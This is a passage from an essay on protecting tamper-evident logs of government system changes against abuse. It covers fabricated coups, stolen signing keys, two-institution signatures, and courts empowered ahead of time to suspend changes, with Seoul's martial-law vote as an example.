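Governments also invent plots. Powell and Thyne exclude alleged plots from their data partly because rulers have reason to fabricate or exaggerate them to justify repression. A leader could have an administrator make an alarming change with a stolen key, blame an opposition party and declare an emergency. The log would prove which key signed the entry but not who used it. Requiring two signatures from different institutions would make this kind of deception harder. Courts should treat an alert as a reason to investigate, never as proof of guilt.

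Finally, exposure only helps if somebody can respond. In the illustration, that means a judge willing to issue an order and police willing to carry it out. If the minister has already replaced both, the alerts will reach people who can only warn others. Foreign governments might cut off aid, but that threatens a small, indebted country far more than a large one that makes its own weapons and AI.

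The responders should therefore have their powers and instructions before any alert arrives. A law could let any one of several courts suspend a change for 48 hours without a full hearing, and require the company that runs the servers to comply even if the ministry objects. In Seoul, lawmakers already knew that a majority vote would end martial law, and soldiers began to leave within ten minutes of the vote passing.
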